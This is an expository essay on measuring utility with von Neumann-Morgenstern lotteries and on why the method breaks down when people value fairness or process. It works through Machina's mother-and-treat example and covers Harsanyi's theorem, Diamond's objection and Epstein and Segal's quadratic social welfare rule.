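# Measuring utility when people care about fairness and process: why lotteries can fail, and what this means for reward learning from human comparisons

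## How choices between lotteries measure utility

In decision theory, the utility of an outcome is a number for how much a person wants it, all things considered. Economists and philosophers describe a rational person as choosing the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Utility can't be observed directly. The standard way to measure it, which comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, is to look at how the person ranks outcomes against lotteries, which are chance processes that yield one of several outcomes with known probabilities. This method suits people who care only about what they end up with, but it can fail when they also care how an outcome comes about, for instance whether a fair chance decided it. Engineers who train AI systems on human comparisons also turn rankings into numbers,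 and they may face the same problem.

The word "utility" has a second use that can cause confusion here. Until the early twentieth century, most writers took utility to be a psychological quantity, often pleasure minus pain, and many still use it as a synonym for welfare. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* instead uses the word for everything that motivates a person, including duty, bodily cravings and concern for others. In this sense, a soldier who knowingly chooses a painful death to save her comrades gives that outcome a high utility, however bad it is for her.

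### Why an order is not enough

At the start of the twentieth century the ordinalists, among them the economist Vilfredo Pareto, doubted that numerical utilities meant anything. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. We can represent that order with the numbers 3, 2 and 1, but 100, 0 and −8 fit her choices just as well. The ordinalists concluded that economics should do without the numbers. According to Quiggin's *Expected utility* (2002), economists of the 1930s and 1940s rebuilt their analysis on preferences alone and seemed to have got rid of utility for good, but von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern revived it almost at once.

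A strict view of science, on which every meaningful statement needs an observable test, partly motivated the ordinalists. Few people hold that view now, but Schwarz thinks the ordinalists' question still needs an answer without it, and he seems right. If a person's utility for something is 5, some fact about her that is not itself a number must make 5 correct and 500 wrong.

Expected utility depends on more than the order of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example in which one gamble offers an even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another offers an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2.5. If the best outcome is assigned 10 instead of 5, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, but the second gamble now has the higher expected utility, 5 against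 3. If utilities represent only the order of outcomes, the advice to maximise expected utility is empty, because the choice between the gambles depends on which numbers are arbitrarily assigned.

What expected utility needs is a scale on which the sizes of differences mean something. A thermometer provides one. Put mercury in a narrow glass tube, mark the level at which water freezes as 0 and the level at which it boils as 100, and divide the distance between them evenly. Both marks are conventions, and Fahrenheit chose others. So it means nothing to call 20 degrees Celsius twice as warm as 10, because the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. But the step from 10 to 20 Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and that stays true in Fahrenheit, where both steps are 18 degrees. A scale with a free zero and a free unit is an interval scale. (Length is different. Only its unit is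 free, and an arm four times as long as a pencil is so in inches as well as in centimetres.)

Expected utility requires only an interval scale. Suppose two utility functions U and U′ differ only in unit and zero, so that U′ = kU + m, where k is positive. Because the probabilities in any gamble add up to 1, its expected utility under U′ is k times its expected utility under U, plus m, and both functions rank gambles the same way. So once we set tea at 1 and coffee at 0 by convention, the ordinalist challenge is only to explain why milk should be −1, say, and not −7.

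### Von Neumann's method

Researchers can measure utility by asking people to choose between lotteries. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had a related idea in 1926, using bets on propositions. Von Neumann's version, which he published with Morgenstern in 1944, is simpler and is also called the standard gamble.

Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. We can fix her utility scale by assigning values to two outcomes, just as the Celsius scale was fixed by the freezing and boiling points of water, so we set U(milk) = 0 and U(tea) = 1. To find the utility of coffee, we offer her a choice between coffee for certain and a fair coin toss that gives her tea on heads and milk on tails. The toss has expected utility ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. If she is indifferent between the two, coffee has utility ½.

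If she prefers the coin toss between tea and milk, the utility of coffee is less than ½, and we lower the chance of tea until she is indifferent between coffee and the lottery. Suppose this happens when the lottery gives tea with probability 1/5 and milk with probability 4/5. Since tea has utility 1 and milk has utility 0, the lottery's expected utility is 1/5, and so is the utility of coffee. The utility of any outcome between the two reference points is the probability of getting the better one that makes the person indifferent between that outcome and the lottery.

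She likes cocoa better than tea, so no lottery between milk and tea could be as good as cocoa. To measure cocoa's utility, we instead look for the lottery between milk and cocoa that she ranks equal to getting tea for certain. If that lottery gives an even chance of each, then 1 = ½ × U(cocoa) + ½ × 0, so U(cocoa) = 2. If it gives a one-in-four chance of cocoa, then U(cocoa) = 4. In general, U(cocoa) = 1/p, where p is the chance of cocoa in the lottery she ranks equal to tea.

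The same method gives a utility for milk on the scale with coffee at 0 and tea at 1, even though milk lies below both reference points. She ranks a lottery with a 1/5 chance of tea and a 4/5 chance of milk equal to coffee, so 0 = 1/5 × 1 + 4/5 × U(milk), and U(milk) = −¼. For someone who would give up a certain coffee only for at least a 7/8 chance of tea, with milk otherwise, U(milk) would be −7. Both people rank the drinks in the same order, but their choices between lotteries distinguish them. Changing the reference points does not change the relative sizes of the steps between drinks. On both scales, the first woman's step from coffee up to tea is four times her step from milk up to coffee.

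These utilities do not show whether an outcome is good in any absolute sense, and they cannot be compared between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two travellers who agree in every ranking of holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, and of lotteries between them. One may still love the prospect of Cardiff while the other thinks all three are bad and Cardiff is the least bad.

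### The axioms and the theorem

In each of these steps we assumed that the woman ranks lotteries by their expected utility. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz defends this assumption against the charge of circularity, which arises because the ordinalists had denied that expected utility made sense at all. He replies that von Neumann uses the principle in reverse, working out a person's desires from her choices rather than her best choice from her beliefs and desires. The method holds her beliefs fixed by using chances she knows, so the results will be wrong if she suspects the coin is biased. Relying on an assumption is legitimate here, as it is when we use a thermometer and assume something about how mercury responds to heat. But the assumption may not hold for everyone. Someone might prefer tea to coffee and coffee to milk, yet prefer coffee to every lottery between tea and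 milk, however close to 1 the chance of tea, and then the method can't assign a number to her utility for coffee.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out the exact conditions a person's preferences must meet for the method to work. A ≻ B means that she prefers A to B, A ∼ B that she is indifferent between them, and A ≿ B that she either prefers A or is indifferent. {pA, (1−p)B} is the lottery that yields A with probability p and otherwise B. A and B can be outcomes or lotteries, so the prize in one lottery may be entry into another.

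| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any A and B, exactly one of A ≻ B, B ≻ A, A ∼ B | She can compare any two options |
| Transitivity | If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C; likewise for ∼ | Her ranking has no loops |
| Continuity | If A ≿ B ≿ C, then B ∼ {pA, (1−p)C} for some p from 0 to 1 | Some lottery between a better and a worse option matches whatever lies between them |
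| Independence | If A ≿ B, then {pA, (1−p)C} ≿ {pB, (1−p)C} for any C and p | Mixing two options in the same proportion with a third does not reverse their order |
| Reduction | If L₁ and L₂ give the same outcomes with the same overall probabilities, then L₁ ∼ L₂ | Only the final chances count, however many draws lead to them |

They proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that she ranks all lotteries by their expected utility. U is unique except for the choice of unit and zero, so any other function whose expected value ranks the lotteries the same way equals kU + m for some positive k. This makes utility an interval scale, like temperature.

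A single lottery shows how the axioms produce the result. Suppose it offers an even chance of coffee or tea. By continuity, she is indifferent between coffee and some lottery between milk and tea, which we found above to be the one with a 1/5 chance of tea. Independence lets us replace coffee with that lottery without changing how much she likes the whole. She now faces a draw that gives her tea half the time and a second draw with a 1/5 chance of tea the other half. By reduction, only the overall chance of tea matters, and it is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/5 = 3/5, which is also the lottery's expected utility. We can convert every lottery between milk, coffee and tea into a chance of tea against milk in this way, and she prefers the larger chance. Completeness ensures that she can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity ensures that her comparisons are consistent with one another.

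Continuity sounds wrong to many people when the worst prize is death. They say they would not accept any risk of dying for $10, yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. The objection to independence is stronger. In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised pairs of money gambles in which many people violate it without seeming irrational. Reduction gets less attention, but it assumes that people care only about the final chances of each prize, not the process that produces them. Someone who would pay for the suspense of a second draw is not indifferent between two lotteries with the same final chances.

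Defenders of the axioms often argue that people who violate them can be led into needless losses. *Risk*, a chapter in an earlier version of Schwarz's textbook, describes a person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She starts with C and pays a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C, so she ends up with C again but has lost three pence. This version of the argument fails, because a person who foresaw the later offers would stop after one trade. But Schwarz then arranges the offers so that, even if she foresees them all, she gives up a penny she could have kept, and he reports similar constructions against almost all preferences that violate the axioms.

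If a person satisfies all five axioms, we can find a function that fits her rankings of lotteries. To call this function a measurement, we must also assume, without proof from the theorem, that it is her true utility function and represents how much she wants each thing.

### What goes into an outcome

The examples so far have used drinks as outcomes without specifying exactly what an outcome such as a cup of coffee includes. Choices measure utility only once this is specified. In *Objects of revealed preference*, Schwarz describes a person who can take an apple or a banana and takes the apple. She may like apples better, or she may have wanted to leave the banana for somebody else. In the second case, she prefers having an apple and leaving the banana for somebody else, so it would be a mistake to expect her to choose the apple when she is alone.

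In *Risk*, Schwarz calls a description of an outcome local if it includes only causal consequences of the choice and entails nothing about what happened at or before the moment of choosing. Any attribute that a local description must leave out is non-local. In *Localism in decision theory*, he lists as non-local the act that brought the outcome about, the state of the world in which the person chose, and the other acts open to her at the time.

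The distinction between local and non-local is fine in the case of risk. Suppose someone turns down a guaranteed £1000 for a gamble and wins nothing. Her frustration is local because it is a later event that her choice helped to cause. The fact that she took a risk when she had a safe option is non-local because it is about the choice itself. If the draw takes place after her death, the money goes to her children, and they never learn how it was decided, nobody will feel frustrated, but she may still care now about not gambling with their inheritance.

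Fairness is non-local when it matters that the recipient of something was chosen by a fair draw rather than by a person. Keeping a promise is also non-local. Two people may each give a neighbour £20 with exactly the same effects, one because he promised to and the other on a whim. The promise was made before the choice, so a purely local description of the outcome cannot include it.

The simple presentation of von Neumann's method leaves out concerns about fairness and process. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz assumes a person who ultimately cares only about "rewards", such as money, goods or pleasant sensations, and he admits that he does so partly to postpone some problems. Under this assumption, a cup of tea is the same reward whether she picks it or wins it, so any two rewards can be prizes in one lottery, and the same reward can appear in as many comparisons as the method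 needs. If we described every option by everything about the occasion that might matter to someone, down to the weekday and the town, no option would ever occur twice and we would have nothing to compare.

Economists mostly define utility over material goods, and they have a reason to do so. As Schwarz explains in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, this restriction lets them derive regularities of consumer behaviour such as the law of demand. It may be accurate enough for predicting what people buy, but it is too narrow for a general account of what people want. For example, it leaves out the preference of a mother who would rather toss a coin than simply give her only treat to one of her two children.

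## Why the method fails when fairness or process matters

The example of the mother with one treat comes from Machina (1989), *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. Diamond (1967) had already made the same point about society at large in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. He compared giving a good to one person outright with tossing a coin for it between two people, and preferred the toss because it gives both a chance. He was objecting to John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, which also rests on axioms about lotteries.

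In Machina's version, a mother can give the treat to her daughter Abbie, give it to her son Ben, or let a fair coin decide. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out her options like this, on the assumption that she tosses the coin in any case, just for fun:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give the treat to Abbie | Abbie gets it | Abbie gets it |
| Give the treat to Ben | Ben gets it | Ben gets it |
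| Let the coin decide | Abbie gets it | Ben gets it |

She prefers the toss to giving the gift directly to either child because the toss is the fairest option. If she had to choose a child herself, she would choose Ben. Schwarz thinks it would be absurd to say that a rational person cannot value fairness, and this seems right.

Yet every result in the bottom row also appears in one of the rows above. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, say the toss differs from the direct gifts in each child's chance of getting the treat. The toss gives both children a chance of one half, however the coin lands, while a direct gift gives one child a chance of 1 and the other a chance of 0. To measure the mother's utilities, we have to decide whether to include these chances in the description of an outcome, and von Neumann's method fails either way.

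### If outcomes say only who gets the treat

Let *a* be the outcome that Abbie gets the treat and *b* the outcome that Ben gets it. The mother's preferences then contradict the axioms in three lines:

1. b ≿ a, because she would rather give the treat to Ben than to Abbie.
2. {½b, ½b} ≿ {½a, ½b}, by independence, if we mix both sides of line 1 with an even chance of b.
3. b ≿ {½a, ½b}, because a lottery in which Ben gets the treat either way is just b.

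But she strictly prefers the toss to b. If she favoured Abbie instead, we could swap a and b and get the same contradiction, and if she favoured neither child, line 1 would still hold. The arithmetic of expected utility gives the same answer, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of U(a) and U(b), which cannot be higher than both.

The proof needs only a fair coin, so it does not depend on how people handle small or awkward probabilities. Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, make this explicit by stating the independence axiom for fair coin tosses alone. Even this weak form rules out a very mild concern for fair chances. In their example, a person would rather have 8 for herself and 5 for you than 7 each. Now suppose a coin toss gives her 1000 and you nothing on heads, and she chooses between the same two splits for tails. She may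 well prefer 7 each, because you would get nothing on heads. This violates independence, which requires her to choose the same split for tails as she would without the coin toss.

A utility function that penalizes unequal results doesn't capture the mother's concern. In one of several such functions that economists have proposed, by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a person's utility is her own income, minus a penalty for each unit by which the other person has more, and minus a smaller penalty for each unit by which the other person has less. This covers ex post fairness, which is fairness in what people end up with, but the mother cares about ex ante fairness, which is fairness in the chances they had. After the toss, one child has the treat and the other has nothing, just as after a direct gift, so any penalty for inequality is the same in both cases. Fudenberg and Levine examine five leading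 models of this kind and find that all of them leave out ex ante fairness if we extend them to lotteries by taking expected utilities.

### If outcomes also say how the treat was allotted

The contradiction disappears if the description of each outcome includes how the choice was made. Ben winning a toss is then a different outcome from his mother choosing to give him the gift. She can prefer the first, and if she does, her preference for the toss no longer conflicts with expected utility.

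Suppose we want to know how much the mother wants each of these outcomes. Let a* be the outcome that Abbie gets the treat directly, without any chance process, and b* the outcome that Ben does. Suppose the mother could also cut the treat in half, and that she ranks this between a* and b*. To find the utility of halving the treat by von Neumann's method, we need the lottery between a* and b* that she ranks equal to halving it.

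No such lottery is possible. If a lottery decides who gets the treat, then a chance process has decided it, and neither a* nor b* has come about. As Schwarz argues in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the lottery's existence would entail both that one of the two outcomes comes about and that neither does. This contradiction is worse than a practical obstacle. We may never be able to build a wheel that gives someone a one-in-a-trillion chance of tea, but we know what winning on it would be like.

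The problem also arises for outcomes that mention a chance, not only for those that include the words "without any chance process". For example, the outcome that Ben gets the treat after winning a fair toss can be a prize only in a fair toss. If we raise Ben's chance to three quarters, he no longer wins a fair toss, so the prize has become a different outcome. Von Neumann's method varies the probability while the prizes stay the same, which is impossible here because changing the probability changes the prize.

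Concerns other than fairness cause the same problem. Someone who dislikes gambling may value having £1000 without having taken an avoidable risk, but that outcome cannot be a prize in a gamble she chose over a safe option. Promises pose a slightly different problem. A man can coherently be unsure whether he made a promise last week, but spinning a wheel today cannot make it true that he did.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers all lotteries between outcomes. With these fuller descriptions, some of those lotteries cannot exist, but completeness still requires the mother to compare them with everything else. For example, she must compare cutting the treat in half with spinning a wheel that gives a three-quarters chance that Ben gets the treat without anyone spinning a wheel. She has no reason to have a view about this, and if she has none, her preferences are incomplete.

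Completeness would require her to rank the impossible lotteries somehow. If she puts them all at the bottom, because they will never do her children any good, continuity fails. The halved treat lies between the two direct gifts, but no lottery between those gifts matches it. Independence also fails. She likes b* at least as much as a*, so an even mix of b* and a* should be at least as good as an even mix of a* with itself, which is a*. But the first mix is at the bottom of her ranking. Putting the impossible lotteries at the top breaks the same two axioms. Some ranking would satisfy all the axioms, but what she wants for her children gives her no reason to have it.

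Leaving the impossible lotteries out of the theory does not help either, because continuity requires a lottery that the person values exactly as much as the halved treat, and no such lottery would remain. Schwarz concludes that once people may care about any aspect of an outcome, either completeness or most of the other axioms become highly implausible. Some theorists reply that a person can rank impossible lotteries, but they then need to explain what such a ranking consists in.

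### What an elicitor gets by asking anyway

In practice, someone measuring the mother's utilities (an elicitor) may never notice the contradiction. When he asks her about a wheel that gives the treat to Ben or to Abbie, she assumes he means an ordinary wheel and answers, so the utility he calculates will be wrong.

To see how wrong it can be, suppose that a direct gift to Ben is worth 10 to her, a direct gift to Abbie 8, and halving the treat 9.5. A lottery that gives Ben the treat with probability p, and Abbie otherwise, is worth the average of the direct gifts plus a bonus of 8p(1−p) for fairness:

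V(p) = 10p + 8(1−p) + 8p(1−p)

The bonus is zero when one child is certain to get the treat and highest, at 2, when the children's chances are equal. If we credit half of the bonus to each child's chance, a half-chance for Ben is worth 6, more than half of 10, and a half-chance for Abbie is worth 5, more than half of 8. This fits Bradley and Stefánsson's hypothesis that a half-chance of a good is often worth more than half as much as the good itself.

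The elicitor sets the utility of a direct gift to Abbie at 0 and of a direct gift to Ben at 1. On that scale, the halved treat should have utility 0.75, because 9.5 is three quarters of the way from 8 to 10. The mother should therefore be indifferent between halving the treat and a lottery with p = 0.75. The table shows what she actually thinks of the lotteries.

| Ben's chance p | Average of direct gifts | Fairness bonus | Worth to the mother |
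|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.174 | 8.35 | 1.15 | 9.5 |
| 0.25 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.75 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 11 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose he starts by giving Ben an even chance. The lottery is then worth 11 to her and halving the treat is worth 9.5, so she prefers the lottery. He lowers Ben's chance to a quarter, and she still prefers the lottery, which is now worth 10. At one eighth it is worth only 9.125, and she would rather halve the treat. He keeps adjusting Ben's chance, p, until she is indifferent, which happens when 8 + 10p − 8p² = 9.5. The only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.17, and he records this as the utility of the halved treat.

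The error is large enough to reverse the elicitor's comparison. For the mother, the step from a direct gift to Abbie up to halving is three times as large as the step from halving up to a direct gift to Ben, but the elicitor's number implies that it is only about a fifth as large. He mistook the value she places on a fair chance for a low opinion of halving.

More questions would give him further contradictions. The mother is indifferent between giving the treat directly to Ben and a lottery in which Ben has a quarter chance of getting it, since both are worth 10 to her. By the method's rule, the outcome he set at 1 must then also have utility 0.25. She also prefers the even lottery, worth 11, to either of its prizes, which no assignment of utilities to those prizes can explain.

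He could instead fix the lottery and vary the certain outcome, which decision analysts call the certainty-equivalent method. With an even chance for each child, he would look for a certain outcome she likes exactly as much as the toss, perhaps a somewhat larger treat that she could divide. That outcome would have to be worth 11. The rule would give it a utility of ½, midway between the utilities of the direct gifts, although she likes it better than either gift.

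### A method built for distorted probabilities

Researchers who measure utility have long known that answers about lotteries can mislead them, mostly because people misjudge probabilities. In 1996, Wakker and Deneffe proposed a remedy in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*. Their tradeoff method compares two gambles, instead of a gamble and a certain outcome, and arranges them so that the probability cancels out.

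One of their examples is an operation whose chance of success nobody knows. The elicitor picks two reference outcomes for the case in which the operation fails: r years of survival, or a better R years. He then asks how many years X after a success would make the patient indifferent between "X if it succeeds, r if it fails" and "x if it succeeds, R if it fails", for some given x. If p is the patient's own probability of success, her indifference means that

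p[u(X) − u(x)] = (1−p)[u(R) − u(r)]

The elicitor asks again with a different starting point y and the same r and R, and she names an answer Y. The right-hand side has not changed, so u(X) − u(x) = u(Y) − u(y). He has found two equal steps in utility without knowing p. It only has to be above zero and the same in every question. He can mark off a scale in equal steps by making each answer the starting point of the next question.

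The tradeoff method can also separate what someone wants from how she handles probabilities. It works even for people who give a stated probability too much or too little weight, as in prospect theory, a model of how people choose under risk. Wakker and Deneffe tried it with questions about money and years of life. Their subjects avoided risk more when years of life were at stake, but the method produced similarly curved utility functions for both. They concluded that the extra caution came from departures from expected utility and had little to do with how much people valued additional years.

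The mother's fairness bonus would cancel in the same way if it were equal in all four gambles, but it depends on which children could win, and that changes with the prizes.

Suppose the elicitor uses a fair coin, with "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat" as his reference outcomes for tails. The mother is indifferent between a toss that gives the treat to Ben on heads and Abbie on tails, and a toss that does the reverse. For the second pair of tosses, suppose a smaller treat would be worth 8 to her as a direct gift to Ben. A toss between the smaller treat for Ben and the whole treat for Abbie is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 8, plus the bonus of 2 for equal chances, which makes 10. A toss that gives Ben the whole treat on both sides is also worth 10, with no bonus because Abbie has no chance. So the mother is indifferent again.

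From these two answers, the elicitor infers that giving the treat to Ben instead of Abbie raises the mother's utility by as much as giving Ben the smaller treat instead of the whole one. If Abbie's getting the treat is worth 8 and Ben's getting it is worth 10, he calculates that the smaller treat for Ben is worth 12. Its real value is 8, and the mother would never choose it over the whole treat. Wakker and Deneffe point out that inconsistent answers can reveal departures from expected utility. A careful elicitor would certainly notice this one, but he still could not work out the correct value from her answers.

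With the fuller descriptions of outcomes, the tradeoff method fails even earlier. Like von Neumann's method, it needs gambles between prizes, and a gift made without chance cannot be the prize of a gamble.

The elicitor could instead use direct scaling, which is easy to do and involves no gambles: the mother rates each outcome between 0 and 100. Wakker and Deneffe object that nothing connects these ratings with the utilities used to calculate expected utility. Even for someone who maximises expected utility perfectly, the ratings might be any numbers that put the outcomes in the right order, which is the objection ordinalists raised a century ago.

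### What is lost

Von Neumann's method was supposed to answer that complaint by giving a criterion for which set of numbers is correct. In the example, we assumed that the direct gifts are worth 10 and 8 and halving 9.5, but we cannot recover those numbers if we know only how the mother ranks those options and the lotteries between the two children. If we replaced every value v in the table with 2 to the power v, she would make exactly the same choices. But the values for Abbie, halving and Ben would then be 256, about 724 and 1024, which would put halving 61 percent of the way from Abbie's value to Ben's instead of 75 percent.

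An elicitor who already knew that the mother cares about fairness could build a scale from lotteries in which both children always get the same thing, since these raise no question of fairness between them. He could then ask which shared outcome she likes exactly as much as a direct gift to Ben. This might well work, but it relies on his knowing that nothing else about those lotteries matters to her, such as whether she took a risk with the children's treats. A general definition of utility cannot assume such knowledge, because its purpose is to identify what the person wants.

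The same problem weakens the argument for maximising expected utility, which depends on the axioms being requirements of rationality. A sensible mother violates one of the axioms if outcomes are described plainly. Including fairness or process in the outcomes can remove the violation, but the axioms then concern lotteries that cannot exist, and it is no longer clear why a rational person should satisfy them.

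Even the money pump argument, which says that circular preferences lead to needless losses, depends on what counts as part of an outcome. A person who pays pennies to trade from C back to C has wasted them only if the final C is otherwise the same outcome as the first. If she cares about which alternatives she turned down, the two may differ. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that this argument also makes substantive assumptions about what people ultimately want. Leonard Savage's theory, which doesn't take probabilities as given, has a similar problem because it requires outcomes to be logically independent of the states of the world.

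None of this shows that expected utility is the wrong rule. Schwarz keeps the rule and accepts that letting people care about anything at all has a drawback, the loss of a popular definition of utility and a popular argument for the rule. Fudenberg and Levine report that social choice theorists have instead responded to Diamond's example by relaxing independence.

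## The first view: keep outcomes plain and drop the independence axiom

Some social choice theorists, who study how a society should rank its options given what its members prefer, answer Diamond by giving up independence. They can then describe an outcome simply as who gets what, because a lottery no longer has to be worth the average of its prizes. The formula for the mother's preferences, V(p) = 10p + 8(1−p) + 8p(1−p), already departs from that average because it is a curved function of Ben's chance p.

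### The case for plain outcomes

The mother cares about her children's chances, and a lottery already specifies those chances, so a theory can represent what she wants without richer outcomes. "Ben gets the treat" can still be a prize in any lottery, with any probability, so none of the impossible lotteries arise. Her ranking by V is complete, transitive and continuous, and it satisfies reduction. The only von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom it violates is independence.

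Describing outcomes plainly also keeps the independence axiom testable. A theorist can always save the axiom by adding an outcome's history to its description, but Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, notes that the axiom then has little force. Any choices that seemed to violate it would only show that two outcomes were different.

The best argument for independence is that a lottery's prizes are mutually exclusive. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, illustrate this with someone who likes a bottle of red wine exactly as much as a steak. She may care whether she gets two thirds of the wine with a third of the steak or the reverse, because she consumes them together. In a lottery she gets only one, so the wine she didn't win can't improve the steak. Fairness is an exception, because even if Abbie wins the toss, Ben's chance of winning was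 part of how his mother treated him.

Bradley and Stefánsson explain her preference by saying that a 50% chance has extra value, but they leave open whether to drop the independence axiom or redescribe the outcomes.

### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's objection

Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 shows how much depends on independence. Suppose that every member of a society ranks lotteries by expected utility, and that society's own ranking satisfies the expected utility axioms too. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, a condition called Pareto indifference. Then society's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, up to a constant:

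W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

The weights can all be positive if we also assume that society prefers a lottery whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Epstein and Segal call this stronger condition strong Pareto.

The proof starts from Pareto indifference, which implies that the social value of a lottery depends only on each member's expected utility. If we toss a coin between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities under the two lotteries. Independence implies that the social value of the toss is also the average of the two lotteries' social values. Social value is therefore a function of the members' expected utilities that preserves averages, so it must be linear.

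Suppose two people each have utility 1 with a good and 0 without it, and society weights them equally. Giving the good to either person makes the sum 1, and so does a fair coin toss, which gives each an expected utility of ½. Harsanyi's society therefore has no reason to toss the coin. Diamond accepted expected utility for the two people but rejected it for society. The mother corresponds to society here.

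### A quadratic rule

Epstein and Segal keep most of Harsanyi's framework. Individuals still maximise expected utility, and society's ranking is continuous and satisfies strong Pareto. In place of independence they put two weaker conditions on society:

- **Mixture symmetry.** If P and Q are equally good, then a lottery with probability α of P and 1−α of Q is exactly as good as the lottery with the two probabilities swapped.
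- **Randomization preference.** If P and Q are equally good, but one person strictly prefers P and another strictly prefers Q, then an even chance of P or Q is strictly better than either.

They defend mixture symmetry by arguing that if P and Q are equally good, the competing claims of those who favour each must balance. It would then be biased to prefer a two-thirds chance of P and a one-third chance of Q to the same lottery with the odds reversed. Independence is stronger, since it makes both mixtures exactly as good as P.

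They prove that a society satisfies all these conditions if and only if it ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of its members' expected utilities,

W = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ + Σᵢ bᵢuᵢ

which must increase with each person's utility and be strictly quasi-concave. Strict quasi-concavity means that halfway between two different, equally good distributions of expected utility there is always a better one.

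The mother's formula is a rule of this kind. If each child has utility 1 with the treat and 0 without it, their expected utilities are simply their chances, so u_Ben = p and u_Abbie = 1−p. Her formula becomes

V = 10u_Ben + 8u_Abbie + 8u_Ben u_Abbie

and the product at the end is the fairness bonus.

Her preferences satisfy mixture symmetry. She assigns a value of 10 both to a direct gift to Ben and to a lottery that gives him a quarter chance. If we choose the direct gift with probability ⅓ and the lottery with probability ⅔, Ben's overall chance is ⅓ + ⅔ × ¼ = ½. If we swap the probabilities, it is ⅔ + ⅓ × ¼ = ¾. Both mixtures are worth 11 to her. An even mixture gives Ben a chance of 5/8 and is worth 11.125, more than any other lottery between the children.

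So if she had a wheel instead of a coin, this mother would give Ben slightly better odds than Abbie. Someone might object that only exactly equal chances are fair, and that a good mother would insist on them even though she would rather Ben had the treat. A rule for such a mother must peak at ½, which violates mixture symmetry.

For a society that treats everyone alike, Epstein and Segal offer a version with one parameter, A, between 0 and 1:

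W = A Σᵢ uᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ uᵢuⱼ

At A = 1, this is the square of the sum of utilities, so it ranks lotteries exactly as Harsanyi's sum does. For smaller A, it is proportional to the squared average utility minus a multiple of the variance in utility across people, and the multiple grows as A falls.

With two people and A = 0, the formula reduces to twice the product of their expected utilities. This case coincides with Scott Garrabrant's more recent proposal, geometric rationality. Garrabrant rejects independence outright. He represents an agent by several weighted utility functions, computes the expected utility of a lottery under each, and takes the weighted geometric mean of the results. If the mother gives weight w to Ben and 1−w to Abbie, a lottery is worth pʷ(1−p)¹⁻ʷ, which is highest when p = w, so that each child's chance equals that child's weight.

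On this scale, however, both direct gifts are worth 0, because one child has no chance. The rule can't represent her preference for Ben over Abbie unless we move the zero points of the children's utilities. Products of utilities depend on where the zero is, but von Neumann's method doesn't determine it. Epstein and Segal's symmetric formula also requires a fixed zero, so to interpret it they assume that everyone's utilities have one and share a unit.

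### Fair chances and fair results

These rules take only expected utilities into account, so they leave out ex post fairness. Suppose the mother is impartial and has a third option, in which both children get a treat on heads and neither does on tails. Each child's chance is one half, as in the ordinary toss, but neither ends up envying the other. The philosopher John Broome used a comparison like this against Harsanyi. Fleurbaey thinks that, intuitively, a direct gift is worse than a toss, which is worse than "both or neither", but none of the simple rules gives that ranking.

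| Rule | Direct gift or toss? | Toss or "both or neither"? |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's sum | Equally good | Equally good |
| Fairness in chances only | Toss | Equally good |
| Fairness in results only | Equally good | Both or neither |

Fudenberg and Levine show that this difficulty is general. In one of their examples, a person gives up money for you because the other side of the coin would leave you with nothing. They add the opposite case, fairness "for me", in which she turns down a chance to enrich herself at your expense, but takes it if the other side of the coin would leave her badly off. Both cases contradict independence because her choice on one side of the coin depends on what would have happened on the other.

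Fehr and Schmidt's model is one of the five that leave out ex ante fairness when we take expected utilities. In Bolton and Ockenfels's model, people care about their share of the total, and in Charness and Rabin's, they care about the total and the lower of the two incomes. In the other two models, Cox and Sadiraj's and Andreoni and Miller's, people value both incomes, but each extra dollar to either person adds less utility than the last.

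The obvious alternative to taking expected utilities is to work out each person's expected income first and apply the model to those averages. With Fehr and Schmidt's model, this produces ex ante fairness but cannot produce ex post fairness. To see why, suppose you win a coin toss on tails, and I would rather win on tails too, so that we share the same fate, than win on heads, so that we have opposite fates. Now assume that my ranking of my own gambles doesn't depend on which side you win on. Then I should still prefer to win on tails when you win on heads, which means I prefer opposite fates to shared ones. This contradicts my original preference if it doesn't matter to me which side of the coin is called heads.

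If a person cares about both kinds of fairness, her ranking of her own gambles therefore depends on what happens to you. This seems acceptable, but it means we can't measure her attitude to risk separately from her attitude to other people.

Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, gives axioms for a rule that combines the two kinds:

V = δ U(expected payoffs) + (1−δ) × expected U(payoffs)

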